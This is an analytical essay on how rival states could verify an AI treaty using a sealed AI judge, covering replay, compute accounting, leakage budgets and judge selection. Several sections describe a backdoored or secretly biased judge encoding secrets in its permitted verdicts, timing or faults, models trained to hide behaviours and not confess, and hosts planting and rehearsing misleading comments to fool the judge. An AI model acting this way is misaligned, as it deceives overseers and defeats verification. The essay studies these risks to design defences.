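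The temperature is a setting that controls how varied the answers are. The random numbers come from a starting value called a seed, and anyone with the seed can generate the same numbers. If A has to use an agreed seed, the replay can calculate the totals and find the gap between the winning token's total and that of the token A sent.

Suppose the replay gives "safe" a total of 7.31, "sound" 7.30 and "toxic" 2.10. If A's answer contains "safe", the gap is zero. If it contains "sound", the gap is 0.01, which rounding could explain. If it contains "toxic", the gap is 5.21, far too large for rounding to explain. The method averages the gap over many tokens, so it can also detect small but consistent differences.

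Karvonen and colleagues found that over 98% of tokens matched exactly when both sides used the same seed. From 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly detect that a provider had substituted a compressed version of the model, which costs less to run and gives very similar answers. The method still worked when the researchers disguised the switch by adjusting the compressed model's temperature, but a simpler test failed. Replay also takes less computing time than the original work, because a model can process a finished answer three to five times as fast as it can write one.

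The method was less reliable when honest answers came from a mixture of chips and setups. Under those conditions, it missed a small change in the temperature of a 30-billion-weight model, from 1.0 to 1.1. B would probably care much more about a switch to a different model, which should be easier to detect. But these tests mainly simulated bugs and cost-cutting, and a government would put more effort into hiding a violation.

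Any tolerance for rounding also gives A some room to cheat. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) acknowledges this limit for a method that compares replayed AI work by meaning. The method can catch a claim that differs too much from the replay, but not a fabrication within the accepted range.

A could also use this room to smuggle out the results of secret work, by choosing between nearly tied tokens to spell out a message. Rinberg and colleagues reduced the hidden information that one model's answers could carry to less than 0.5% of the maximum, or about 0.1 bits per token. But a data centre with 200,000 chips might produce 400 million tokens a second. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that A could send out a one-terabyte model in under three days at that rate.

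Exactly repeatable answers would close most of this gap, and they may be practical. The same source reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek has published software that makes one of its leading models repeatable, apparently with little loss of speed. A could still send a few bits by faking an occasional hardware failure, which might be enough to report that a secret experiment had worked.

### Why training is harder to replay

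When the auditing environment replays an answer, it can feed in the text that A's model had written up to each point, so one mismatched token doesn't affect the next comparison. In training, though, each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so a tiny rounding difference can grow over thousands of steps. One remedy, described in *Hawkeye* (Badash, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), is to round the intermediate results so that small errors don't accumulate. Even then, repeating the whole run would take about as much computation as the original.

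Comparing only the finished models doesn't work either. *SciCheck* (2026) points out that two honest runs of the same procedure will produce different, equally valid models if they start from different random weights. But if the developer has committed to the starting weights and the data, an inspector can repeat a few training steps and get the same result, apart from rounding differences. *OVIG* (2026) describes an existing method called Proof-of-Learning, in which the developer saves intermediate versions of the model so that an inspector can replay selected steps.

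Saving many versions of a large model is expensive. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that instead records a small fingerprint of the weights before and after every training step, along with a hash of the data. The fingerprint after one step must match the fingerprint before the next, which makes it hard for A to swap in different weights between steps. The system also replays about 1% of the steps, chosen at random, to check that the declared data and code produced the change in weights.

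In tests on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights, this method detected nearly all data tampering at levels that could meaningfully poison a model. It slowed training of the largest model by at most 19%. But like the sampled proofs described earlier, these random replays would probably miss a change to only a few steps.

Liu and Sharma designed the system to help researchers trust one another's published results. The program that signs the records runs on the developer's own computer, and they assume the developer can't imitate or alter it. That assumption may be reasonable for a university laboratory, but a state could assign hundreds of engineers to imitating or altering the program. Under a treaty, the replays would need to run in the auditing environment or on other hardware that A couldn't secretly control.

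### Accounting for every chip

Replay can confirm the work that A has declared. To find work that A has not declared, B can compare the declared work with everything A's chips could have done, a method called compute accounting. Here is an invented account for 10,000 chips over 30 days:

| Use | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Training, confirmed by replay | 5.0 million |
| Answering customers, confirmed by replay | 1.2 million |
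| Idle or under repair | 0.6 million |
| Unexplained | 0.4 million |
| **Total available** | **7.2 million** |

The unexplained 0.4 million chip-hours are less than 6% of the total. But if each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, that is enough time for about 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations, which is more than the draft treaty discussed earlier would allow for an entire training run. The accounts therefore have to be very accurate.

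An operator's records can be inaccurate even when it is honest. Chips often repeat calculations during training because this takes less memory than storing the results. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of an operator that declares a run of 10²⁵ operations when its chips did 1.5 × 10²⁵. The other party to the agreement can't tell from the totals whether the extra operations were repeated calculations or a second, secret run.

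A could also exaggerate how long its declared work took. Suppose it ran an efficient program for 4 million chip-hours but gave B a slower version that produces the same results in 5 million. Replaying the slow version would reproduce both the results and the declared time, and A would have a million chip-hours to use for something else. To catch this, B needs to estimate how fast the job could have run, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved research problem.

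B also has to confirm that idle chips were idle. A controls the software that reports a chip's power use, so it could replay an old reading. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) tested a sensor that an inspector could clamp around a chip's power cable. Five-second recordings from the sensor were enough to distinguish training, answering questions and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including for previously unseen models.

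The researchers then tried four ways to disguise training. The most successful was to mix brief updates to a small add-on model with ordinary answers, which reduced detection to between 48% and 88%. An extra test for the short dip in current that each update causes raised detection to at least 98%. The four tricks also slowed training by 28% to 69%, so a cheat would need more chips or more time.

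Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a system that learned what declared work looks like and raised an alarm at anything else, so it didn't need examples of cheating. Kimpson hid training by alternating it with declared work. The system detected all 188 periods of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

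The system depended on an honest recording of the declared work. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm level, the system completely missed one kind of hidden training. It also raised no false alarms, so it appeared to be working perfectly. Kimpson compares this to proving that a reference warhead is genuine, and advises inspectors to watch the recording and then test the system with hidden training of their own.

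Both experiments used a single chip, and Kimpson's model had only 168 million weights. A data centre runs thousands of chips on many different jobs, and B would need a reference recording for every kind of declared work.

### Hidden data centres and earlier work

None of these methods can detect work in a data centre that B doesn't know about. A could give the judge genuine and complete records from every declared site while training the banned model somewhere else.

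To guard against hidden sites, Scher and colleagues would track sales of AI chips, buy up broken chips so that nobody can repair them secretly, and look for unusual heat and power use. A data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much electricity as a small city. They suggest that inspectors might also visit aluminium smelters, which need a lot of power too, to make sure nobody has converted one into a data centre. Baker and colleagues add whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence agencies. These methods need little new technology, but it is unclear how well they would work against a determined state. They are much more likely to reveal a huge site than the handful of chips that Scher and colleagues worry about.

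B also has no hashes from before monitoring began. A might have trained a banned model the previous year and could now use it as the starting point for a declared run. The treaty could require A to commit to all its existing models on the first day. That would stop A from altering them later, but it would not show how A had trained them, and A could leave one out. A might later be able to bring the missing model in through the gateway, disguised as ordinary customer requests, because the design doesn't limit hidden messages in incoming traffic.

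### What the judge can find by comparing records

A capable judge could help expose false or missing records by looking for contradictions and gaps in the records it receives. Suppose A's log lists 4 million training documents for a model, but the data folder contains only 3 million and the code reads each one once. At least one of these records is false or incomplete. The judge might also notice that the experiments are numbered 41, 42 and 44, or that an engineer mentioned a result that appears nowhere in the files. It could then answer "unsure because records are missing", and B could send human inspectors.

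Commitments make it harder to avoid such contradictions. A has to send its hashes during the work, so it must prepare any false log then, before it knows what B will ask. The false log would also have to match any replay in the auditing environment. A well-prepared host could still use its own AI models to check its forgeries for mistakes. And if it kept a secret project entirely separate, the declared files might contain no trace of that project.

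Rowstron's comparison of scientific papers with their published code tested a small part of this ability, but it didn't include training logs forged to match the code.

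## What a yes-or-no answer gives away

If A hands over genuine and complete records, protecting its secrets depends on limiting the information that leaves the room. Even a one-word verdict gives B some information, and the maximum amount is simple to calculate.

### Counting in bits

A bit is the information in an answer when two answers are possible and equally likely. A more surprising answer carries more. If B thought beforehand that an answer had probability p, it carries

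−log₂ p

bits. An answer with a probability of 1/2 carries 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/8 carries 3.

Suppose B is 99% sure that A is complying. The answer "compliant" then carries about 0.014 bits, and "not compliant" carries about 6.6 bits. The average is 0.99 × 0.014 + 0.01 × 6.6, or about 0.08 bits. Routine inspections would therefore reveal very little, and most of the information would come from the rare "not compliant" answer.

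The average is highest when every answer is equally likely. It can't exceed 1 bit with two possible answers, 1.6 bits with three, or 2 bits with four. Rowstron's limit of 80 bits comes from 40 questions with four possible answers each. Most of the information in a verdict is what the treaty is meant to provide, but the limit also covers anything else B might infer from it. On average, a yes-or-no answer can at most double B's chance of guessing a secret. After 80 bits, B's chance of guessing a random 256-bit encryption key would still be no better than 1 in 2¹⁷⁶. However, Rowstron's limit applies to a single session, and four sessions could reveal the whole key.

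B's existing beliefs also matter. Macdonald and Kemp (2018), in *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols*, measure how much closer to the truth an inspection brings the inspector. They split this into two parts:

learning = information in the result + correction of the inspector's mistaken expectations

If 99% of A's training runs comply and B already knows this, B learns an average of 0.08 bits from each verdict. If B had thought that half of them comply, it learns 1 bit. If B had thought that only a tenth comply, it learns an average of about 3.3 bits, even though each verdict is only a yes or no. A can calculate the 0.08 bits by itself, but to calculate the rest it has to guess what B believes. Macdonald and Kemp found no general upper limit on the total. They also found that an inspector usually learns less from each repeated measurement of the same warhead.

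### Who chooses the questions

Suppose A keeps the size of its newest model secret, and B knows only that the model has fewer than a trillion weights. B asks whether it has more than 500 billion. The judge answers no, so B asks whether it has more than 250 billion, and so on. Each answer halves the range of possible sizes. Twenty answers shrink the range by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million, so B then knows the size to within about a million weights.

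If the treaty allows only one fixed question, such as whether the model has more than 500 billion weights, B learns which half of the range the number of weights falls in. B learns nothing more by asking again about the same model. Even a fixed list of 20 evenly spaced thresholds would only narrow the number to a range of about 48 billion.

But a fixed list protects A only if A has checked what is on it. B could propose 20 questions in advance, each asking for one binary digit of the model's size, and together the answers would be as precise as before. A could reasonably refuse, because no treaty rule depends on the seventh of those digits.

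B may also be able to choose which files a question covers. It could then ask the same question about smaller and smaller groups of files until it found the one it wanted. The two sides could prevent this by choosing the files with random numbers that neither side controls.

### Leaks around the answer

The limit on what a one-word answer can reveal doesn't cover the answer's timing, which B also sees. If the judge takes three minutes over one training run and three hours over another, B can guess that the second run left many more records. Duddu and He had to deal with a similar leak, in which the time their model took to write an answer could reveal how many categories several private lists had in common.

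A sabotaged machine that signals by delaying its verdict could send more than one bit at a time. An hour contains 3.6 million milliseconds, so a verdict that could arrive in any of them might carry almost 22 extra bits.

Faults can carry a message too. In a room where several machines must agree, B's machine can block a verdict by faking a malfunction. Cankaya counts this as a leak of one bit per fault and wants the two sides to agree in advance on how many faults they will tolerate. But B also learns from the inspections that run normally, because the message can depend on which ones fail. If B's machine may fail in up to 3 of 100 inspections, there are 166,751 possible patterns of failure, enough to carry about 17 bits. That is far fewer than the 100 bits it could send with no limit, but it is nearly six bits per fault.

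The limit can't be zero, because machines sometimes fail even when nobody has tampered with them. A could also use its allowance to block verdicts against it, so the treaty should require a new inspection after every fault.

An explanation can reveal far more than a verdict. Rinberg and colleagues calculate the most information a model's text could hide by summing log₂ of the number of acceptable choices for each token. With 200,000 possible tokens at each position, an unrestricted explanation of 100 tokens could carry about 1,760 bits. Real explanations would carry much less, since most token sequences are nonsense. But even an honest explanation might describe A's training method, and a filter that blocked the method's name could miss the description.

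A leak is hardest to spot when the judge uses permitted answers as a code. Suppose B has secretly trained the judge to answer "unsure" in borderline cases when the next binary digit of a secret is 1, and to answer normally when it is 0. Forty borderline cases could then reveal 40 digits. The output filter would let every answer through, and the machines in the room would all give the same answer because they run the same model. A might notice the code if it could read the judge's reasoning, but a well-trained judge would probably give a plausible reason for each "unsure".

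Arms controllers met a version of this problem in 1978. The United States was considering a system that would let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The system's messages would have carried digital signatures that the Soviets could check and the Americans could not forge. Simmons recounts the discovery that such signatures could hide extra information in *The history of subliminal channels* (1998). One hidden bit per silo could have revealed whether it held a missile.

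According to ScienceBlogs' *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018), the US National Security Agency accepted that the trick worked in theory but thought it would be easy to prevent in practice. This account relies heavily on Simmons's own, written about 20 years after the events. The technical point is much better established. The first methods could hide only a couple of bits, but by 1998 the most popular signature schemes could potentially hide a couple of hundred.

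Rowstron's protocol attaches a signed certificate to every two-bit answer. The signature is much longer than the answer and could carry extra information, so the 80-bit limit holds only if A can trust the program that signs. Rowstron would publish that program for both sides to inspect, but A would still have to trust the hardware to run it faithfully.

### Why a few bits can matter

For a whole data centre, Cankaya aims to keep hidden leaks below a kilobit (1,000 bits) a second, but warns that even "single-digit bits" could matter in the auditing room. The limits differ partly because of who might exploit the leak. At the data centre, B mainly worries that A will smuggle out the results of secret work, and a leak that slow makes large-scale cheating impractical. In the auditing room, A worries about a machine B controls that can read A's model weights, customer data and training data.

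Such a machine can also work out which facts are worth stealing. It could read all of A's experiments and send three bits to identify which of eight research approaches had worked best, which could save B months of work. A can make stolen encryption keys and passwords useless by changing them after every inspection, but it can't do the same for a research result.

### What the remedies cost

The simplest protection is a fixed list of questions, but it stops B from following up on something suspicious. Rowstron's design allows follow-up questions, but B's AI agent asks them from outside the enclosure, so B sees every intermediate answer. The two sides could instead put that agent inside the enclosure with the judge. It could then ask any number of questions, and only the final verdict would leave. B would have to agree on the agent's instructions beforehand and could not redirect it during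 the inspection.

Shumailov and colleagues suggest another compromise, in which the trusted party has limited authority to decide which queries to run. A joint office could use this authority to reject questions unrelated to a rule.

A leakage budget sets a limit on the total from all sources. Here is an invented budget for one inspection a month:

| Source | Rule | Most it could carry in a year |
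|---|---|---|
| Verdicts | Three possible answers | 19 bits |
| Timing | Release at noon on an agreed day | 0 bits |
| Faults | No more than one failed inspection | 4 bits |
| Explanations | No more than two, each from a list of 16 reasons | 8 bits |
| **Total** | | **31 bits** |

This budget would protect a 256-bit key or a model's weights, but not a secret that fits into a few bits, such as whether A has given up on a project. The budget also treats all bits as equal, although some secrets are worth more than others. Macdonald and Kemp suggest that the host give each property of a warhead its own weight, but they expect the host to keep these weights private because the weights show what it most wants to protect. A might therefore reject a harmless-looking question without being able to tell B why.

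A budget can also run out. If B has used up its allowance by October, A could break the rules in November with less fear of an inspection. The treaty could reserve part of the budget for the end of the year.

A fixed release time removes the timing leak but delays the verdict. Rowstron suggests waiting the same interval, such as 20 minutes, before giving each answer, though he did not build this into his system. Forty questions would then take more than 13 hours, which is acceptable for an inspection of old records. A monthly release would be a bigger problem if B is trying to stop a training run that will finish in a week.

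Limiting output can also reduce how much the two sides need to trust the hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers combining such limits with on-site staff who have little contact with the outside world, in a data centre that both sides trust. According to the paper, better chip security will probably take substantial research, but simpler measures like these might be available sooner if governments accept them.

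Pooling combines several sites into one verdict. Suppose A has 20 sites, and B thinks each has an independent 99% chance of complying. If B is right, separate verdicts would give B an average of 1.6 bits of information in total, and a single verdict on whether all 20 comply would give about 0.7. A sabotaged judge that used its verdicts as a code could send up to 20 bits with separate verdicts but only 1 with a pooled verdict. If the pooled verdict is "not compliant", B doesn't learn which sites broke the rule.

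The drawback is that B must then search 20 sites. Pooling also raises the false alarm rate. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of innocent sites, it will wrongly flag about 18% of innocent groups of 20.

Another option is to add randomness to the answers. Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for doing this. It requires that changing any one record can change the probability of any output by no more than a fixed factor:

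P(output with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(output without it)

The same must hold with the two sides swapped. A smaller ε means more privacy.

For example, a computer could flip a virtual coin before releasing a verdict. If the coin lands heads, the computer releases the true verdict, and if tails, it picks one of the two verdicts at random. The released verdict is then correct 75% of the time and wrong 25%, so the factor is 3 and ε is about 1.1. Each verdict carries at most 0.19 bits, but an innocent host would fail one inspection in four. B could repeat the inspection to average out the errors, but that would also reduce the privacy.

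Randomness works better for counts. Suppose the judge flags 400 of 10,000 files, and the computer adds a small random number and releases 397. B can see that there are hundreds of suspicious files, but can't tell whether any particular file is among them. This would suit a rule that limits how much of a certain material A may use, but not a complete ban, because B might be looking for a single forbidden file, and the method is designed to hide the effect of any single file.

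### After "not compliant"

If the verdict goes against A, B needs grounds before it can accuse A in public or leave the treaty. A will not want to supply them, especially if it is innocent.

Some nuclear verification designs protect a host's secrets only if it passes. The ideal warhead check, according to *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017), reveals nothing about an honest host's weapon except that it is genuine. With the preloaded neutron detectors described earlier, a failed test can expose part of the secret image. Philippe and colleagues, in their paper for the Institute of Nuclear Materials Management, saw this as an extra reason for the host not to cheat. The same rule would be harsh with a sealed AI judge, because the judge might misread an innocent host's files.

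Cankaya points out that a failed check doesn't show whether the cause was cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory. If A can blame every failure on a malfunction, the inspections no longer deter cheating, but if B treats every failure as cheating, the agreement will soon collapse. Cankaya cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

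The proposed solution is stepwise disclosure, in which the two sides agree beforehand on a series of increasingly revealing steps. Cankaya requires the series to end in a finding of either technical error or malice, but leaves the steps open. They might look like this:

1. The room repeats the inspection on fresh machines. B learns whether the verdict stands, which is at most 1 bit.
2. The judge names the rule that A seems to have broken. With eight rules, this is at most 3 bits.
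3. The room releases the hash of the suspicious record. If there are a million records, this is about 20 bits, and the contents stay secret.
4. A shows B the relevant passage, with the judge's reasons for objecting to it.
5. B's inspectors visit the site, read the surrounding records and question the staff.

The process would stop as soon as A had cleared itself. In the virology example, B might learn at the third step that the problem was one folder, and A might then choose to show B the plan for a general science library. A would reveal one harmless document and keep everything else secret.

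The fourth step needs a change to Rowstron's protocol, which encrypts the judge's whole log as one file. If A gave B the key, B could read the reasoning behind every answer in the session and everything the judge had read. The judge could instead encrypt each finding separately and commit to all of them. A could then open one finding and prove it was unaltered. The treaty would have to specify which finding A must open, or A could pick one that made A look innocent.

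Stepwise disclosure gives B a reason to want false alarms, because each one brings B closer to seeing A's files. A judge that B had secretly biased towards "not compliant" could do more damage this way than by sending hidden bits. The treaty could limit how often B may go beyond the third step, or give A an equivalent look at B's records whenever an alarm proves false.

A might also refuse to continue. If the treaty treats a refusal as proof of guilt, an honest host may have to reveal an unrelated military secret to clear itself. If a refusal has no consequences, a guilty host will always stop before the fourth step. The treaty could require that someone examine the record but let A choose who does it, such as inspectors from a third country.

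## Whether two rival states could trust the same AI model

Even if A and B agree on the question, the records and the limits on leaks, they still have to choose the model that will read the files. As with the nuclear devices, the host will want certification that its secrets are safe, and the inspecting party will want authentication that the verdict is true.

Certification depends mostly on strictly limiting what the judge can output. If the judge can release only one word at a fixed time, A's secrets are fairly safe even if B built the model to steal them. Authentication is harder, because nobody can read a model's weights and confirm that the model will judge fairly.

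A model has one advantage over a nuclear device. A and B can compare hashes to confirm that their copies are identical, so they don't need to pick copies at random or worry about who held the file last. But each side could study its copy for years without learning how the model will treat new records.

A has to fear a false accusation as well as a leak. B might have trained the judge to answer "not compliant" whenever the code has comments in A's language and the logs use A's usual date format. A would then fail even if it had complied, and B could demand to see more of its files. B, in turn, has to fear that A trained the judge to answer "compliant" whenever it sees a secret phrase. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* takes such efforts seriously, with a threat model that includes states that spend billions of dollars to subvert verification.

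China and the United States are already suspicious of each other's models. According to Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, China's national vulnerability database listed what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned internal use of the model. US officials have considered extra security reviews of Chinese models. The listing doesn't prove that anyone planted a backdoor, but Beijing would find it hard to accept Claude as a treaty judge after a leading Chinese company banned its staff from using it.

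### Four candidates

A and B could use a model with public weights, borrow one from a third country, train one together or each supply their own. For each option, the table shows who could have hidden a bias in the model and who could privately run a copy to look for records that produce the wrong verdict.

| Candidate | Who could have hidden a bias | Who could practise in private |
|---|---|---|
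| Open-weight model | Its developer, or anyone who slipped text into its training data | A, B and everyone else |
| Third country's model | Its developer, or a spy working there for A or B | The developer, and anyone who obtains the weights |
| Jointly trained model | Either side, through the data or code it contributes | Both sides, unless the weights stay in a shared building |
| One model from each side | Each side, in its own model | Each side with its own model, and with the other's if it has a copy |

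Both sides can test an open-weight model as much as they like. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) recommends that the two countries start by cooperating on how to govern such models, because the models are technically verifiable and both countries have an interest in them. The article is about safety rules for open models, not treaty judges. It also acknowledges that US officials are uneasy about China's lead in open models. Washington might have to choose between a strong judge from a Chinese company and a weaker one from elsewhere.

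A closed American model would be no easier to agree on. Dong explains in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that Beijing sees an evaluation system built on US companies' closed models as inseparable from those companies' interests. But Shumailov and colleagues warn that attackers can use an open model's weights to prepare misleading inputs efficiently on their own computers, so an open model may not be the best choice either.

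They also suggest that a neutral party could host and run the judge. If a third country supplied the model and kept its weights secret, A and B could not practise against it, but they could not study it either. Both states would have to trust the developer's honesty and its defences against two of the world's most capable intelligence services. If only A stole the weights, only A could practise, which would be worse for B than an open model.

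A and B could train a judge together in the jointly inspected data centre that Harack and colleagues propose. Both would see all the data and code. They would probably use only published training methods, since neither would want to reveal its best ones to the other. The judge might therefore be weaker than a model either side could build alone.

A joint model could also break the treaty. A common estimate for the computing that a training run needs is

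operations = 6 × weights × training tokens

Training a model with 70 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens would take about 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations, over four times the cap in the draft treaty described earlier, so the treaty would have to exempt its own judge. If the finished weights never left the shared building, neither side could practise on the model in private, though both could run agreed tests there.

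### Searching a model for hidden behaviour

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model receives a particular trigger, such as a phrase in a file. In 2022, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues proved that a dishonest developer can plant a backdoor that no feasible amount of testing will find, if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. They also proved that, for some simple kinds of model, even someone who can read all the weights can't find the backdoor. They did not prove this stronger result for large language models, so practical methods might still find most real backdoors.

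The US intelligence research agency IARPA paid several teams to develop such methods in a programme called TrojAI, which began in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that the teams settled on two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. It is fast, but it works best on small models and when researchers have similar models to compare. Trigger inversion works backwards from a suspicious output to the input that would cause it. It was arguably more successful, especially as the models grew, but it takes much more computing.

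The programme scored its detectors on a scale where 1 means a detector always ranks a backdoored model as more suspicious than a clean one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. In one test on language models, where every trigger worked more than 95% of the time, four teams' detectors scored 1. The researchers then tried the detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, and the scores varied widely, with the worst close to guessing. In an earlier test on models that answered questions, weaker triggers had lowered the typical score by less than 0.05, so weaker triggers do not affect every detector equally.

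An unreliable trigger could still be worth planting. Suppose the judge normally catches 90% of violations, and A's trigger changes "not compliant" to "compliant" half the time. B would then catch A only 45% of the time.

Innocent flaws make backdoors harder to identify. A model can learn a false shortcut during training, such as recognising cows by the grass around them, and Reese and colleagues found that detectors often mistook these shortcuts for backdoors. An honest supplier might therefore be accused of sabotage, while a dishonest one could claim that a real backdoor was an accident. Cankaya asks whether the risk of discovery could deter states from planting backdoors, and this excuse would weaken that deterrent.

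The two sides also can't simply repair a model they suspect has a backdoor. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem, because some of the weakness may remain after treatment. A and B would do better to choose another model. The programme also left out models with more than about 7 billion weights, advanced reasoning models, and agents that use tools, and a sealed judge would probably be all three.

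*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent experiment with larger models. The researchers gave 56 versions of an open model with 70 billion weights one hidden behaviour each, from a list of 14 that included flattering users and secret loyalty to a country. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary conversation, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, which used another model to write many text openings for the tested model to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

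Tools that used access to the weights to examine the model's internal calculations did worse than the best tools that used only its answers. Results also depended heavily on how the behaviour was trained into the model. When the training used documents describing the behaviour, the best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time. When it used example conversations, and the model also had the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing, the tool offered little advantage over ordinary conversation with the model. A state that wanted to hide a bias could choose the training method that makes it harder to detect.

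These figures probably underestimate what a government could find, because the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and inexpensive model, and it stopped after a fixed amount of work. But many of the hidden behaviours were general habits that showed up in ordinary conversation, and an investigator would have far fewer chances to notice a bias that appeared only when the judge read one country's training logs.

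### Instructions planted in the records

A may be able to mislead a judge that has no backdoor by planting a comment in its own files. Rowstron's protocol can't keep such comments out, but it makes the attack harder because A has to plant them before the audit begins. The inspecting party can also use some of its questions to have the judge search for planted text. If A's search tool hides a file that the judge later opens, the judge can detect the false search result and stop the audit.

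Rowstron thinks these checks would probably catch a dishonest host, but he did not measure how often planted instructions succeed. Cankaya lists resistance to such instructions as an open research question. Another is whether progress in AI will strengthen the inspecting models as much as the models they inspect.

Even a low success rate in ordinary tests would offer little comfort if A could practise. Suppose only one misleading comment in 1,000 changes the verdict. If A has to choose one without testing it, its chance of success is 0.1%. If A has a copy of the judge and can try 5,000 comments at home, its chance of finding at least one that works is

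1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

A would then put only that comment in its files. The cross-checked room described earlier would make A's practice more reliable. Its machines must all produce identical answers, so a comment that worked on A's copy should also work in the room if the other files and settings were the same. B therefore needs to know how often an attacker with months to prepare would fool the judge, which could be much more often than an untested comment would.

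Choosing the judge late could protect B. A commits to its records by sending hashes while the work is under way, so the two sides could choose the judge afterwards, at random, from a list of approved models. A would then have to plant a comment that fooled most of the models on the list. A model that did not exist when A sent its hashes would protect B more, because A could not have tested comments on it. But some comments might fool new models as well as old ones, and each new judge would need its own search for backdoors.

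An ordinary program could also remove the comments from the code before the judge reads it a second time. If the judge cleared A with the comments and flagged it without them, human inspectors could look into the difference. This would miss instructions hidden in file names or in the training data, which can't be removed because the judge needs them.

### Checking how the judge was trained

Since tests on a finished model can't rule out a backdoor, A and B might want to check how the judge was trained. This should be easier than checking the host's own training runs, because the judge isn't secret. Both sides can see the data and repeat the training calculations themselves, without a zero-knowledge proof.

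Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025), in *Pots*, designed a check for each step of training:

1. The trainer updates the model with one batch of data, then gives the auditor the new weights, the data and the settings.
2. The auditor starts from the same earlier weights and repeats the step, but updates only the last layer or the last few layers.
3. The auditor compares the two sets of new weights for those layers and rejects the step if they are too far apart.

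The distance is

d = √Σ(aᵢ − tᵢ)²

where aᵢ is a weight the auditor calculated and tᵢ is the trainer's value for it. If three weights differ by 0.001, 0.002 and 0.002, the distance is 0.003. The auditor sets the limit by repeating honest training several times and seeing how much the results vary.

The check relies on the last layer being especially sensitive to backdoor training, and it takes about a third as long as the training step. Seddik and colleagues report that it reliably detected attacks in which 10% of a batch was poisoned. At that level, one of their models refused an average of 56% of harmless requests that contained the trigger, although the results varied widely. They argue that earlier methods, which compare versions of a model saved at intervals, do not reliably detect the small weight changes needed for a backdoor.

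Because the method can check every step, it could catch a change that random replays would probably miss. But the tests used models with only 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights. The limit could also be harder to set for a large model trained on thousands of chips, because of rounding differences between them.

A successful check would prove that the declared data and code produced the declared weights, but not that the data was harmless. Suppose B openly contributes 10,000 practice audits in which every project that uses a certain file name is guilty. The judge could learn to treat that file name as evidence of guilt, even though every training step passed the check.

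A and B would therefore have to search the training data as well, and they would need AI models for this too, because 10 trillion tokens is too much for people to read. Each side could use its own model in private and object to anything suspicious, so they would not first have to agree on a model to examine the judge's training data. Either side could still miss a pattern spread thinly across millions of documents.

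It may be too late to check how existing models were trained. Developers often publish a model's weights without its training data, and the two sides can't repeat a training run without that data. One of Cankaya's example treaty rules would require developers to send an independent body commitments to every saved version of a model and to the data used between versions. If states adopted such a rule now, a judge chosen several years later could have a training history that both sides can check.

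### Two judges instead of one

If neither side will accept the other's model as a judge, each could supply its own. The error rates then depend on how the treaty combines the two verdicts. Suppose each judge misses 10% of violations and falsely flags 2% of innocent hosts, and their mistakes are independent.

If a flag from either judge is enough for a finding of "not compliant", a guilty host escapes only when both judges miss the violation. The chance of that is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. An innocent host has to satisfy both judges, so the false alarm rate is 1 − 0.98², or about 4%.

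If the treaty requires both judges to flag a violation, an innocent host gets a false alarm only when both wrongly flag it, which has a probability of 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%. But a guilty host escapes if either judge misses the violation, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9², or 19%.

Two AI models are unlikely to make independent mistakes. They learn from much of the same public text, and some developers train their models on the output of others. If each judge makes a certain mistake with probability p, and the correlation between their mistakes is ρ, the chance that both make it is

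p² + ρp(1 − p)

A correlation of 0 means that the mistakes are independent, and 1 means that the judges always make them together.

| Correlation | Misses if one flag is enough | False alarms if one flag is enough | Misses if both must flag | False alarms if both must flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 4.0% | 19% | 0.04% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 3.6% | 17.2% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 3.0% | 14.5% | 1.0% |
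| 1 | 10% | 2% | 10% | 2% |

Even a correlation of 0.2 nearly triples the misses under the one-flag rule and increases the false alarms under the two-flag rule about tenfold. At a correlation of 1, using two judges is no better than using one.

Evidence from TrojAI suggests that independent development can help. Reese and colleagues found that combining backdoor detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team. However, the advantage of combined detectors was less consistent on held-out data, and the detectors were specialised programs, so the result doesn't establish how closely the judgments of two language models reading training logs would correlate.

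A and B could measure the correlation themselves by giving both judges the same invented cases. If each judge misses 10 of 100 violations, and 4 of those misses are shared, then both judges miss 4% of violations, compared with the 1% expected if their misses were independent. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.33. A and B would need many more than 100 cases for a precise figure, and separate tests on innocent records to measure shared false alarms.

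Deliberate deception could produce more shared mistakes than those tests suggest. Cankaya points to earlier software research that ran different versions of a program side by side, so that an attacker needed one input that defeated them all. A would face the same problem with two judges, but if it had copies of both, it could keep testing comments until one fooled them both. B might therefore want to keep its model secret. That would be difficult in the cross-checked room, where every cluster would need to run both models so that the machines could compare results. B's weights would then sit on a machine that A supplied, so B would probably offer a model it was willing to lose.

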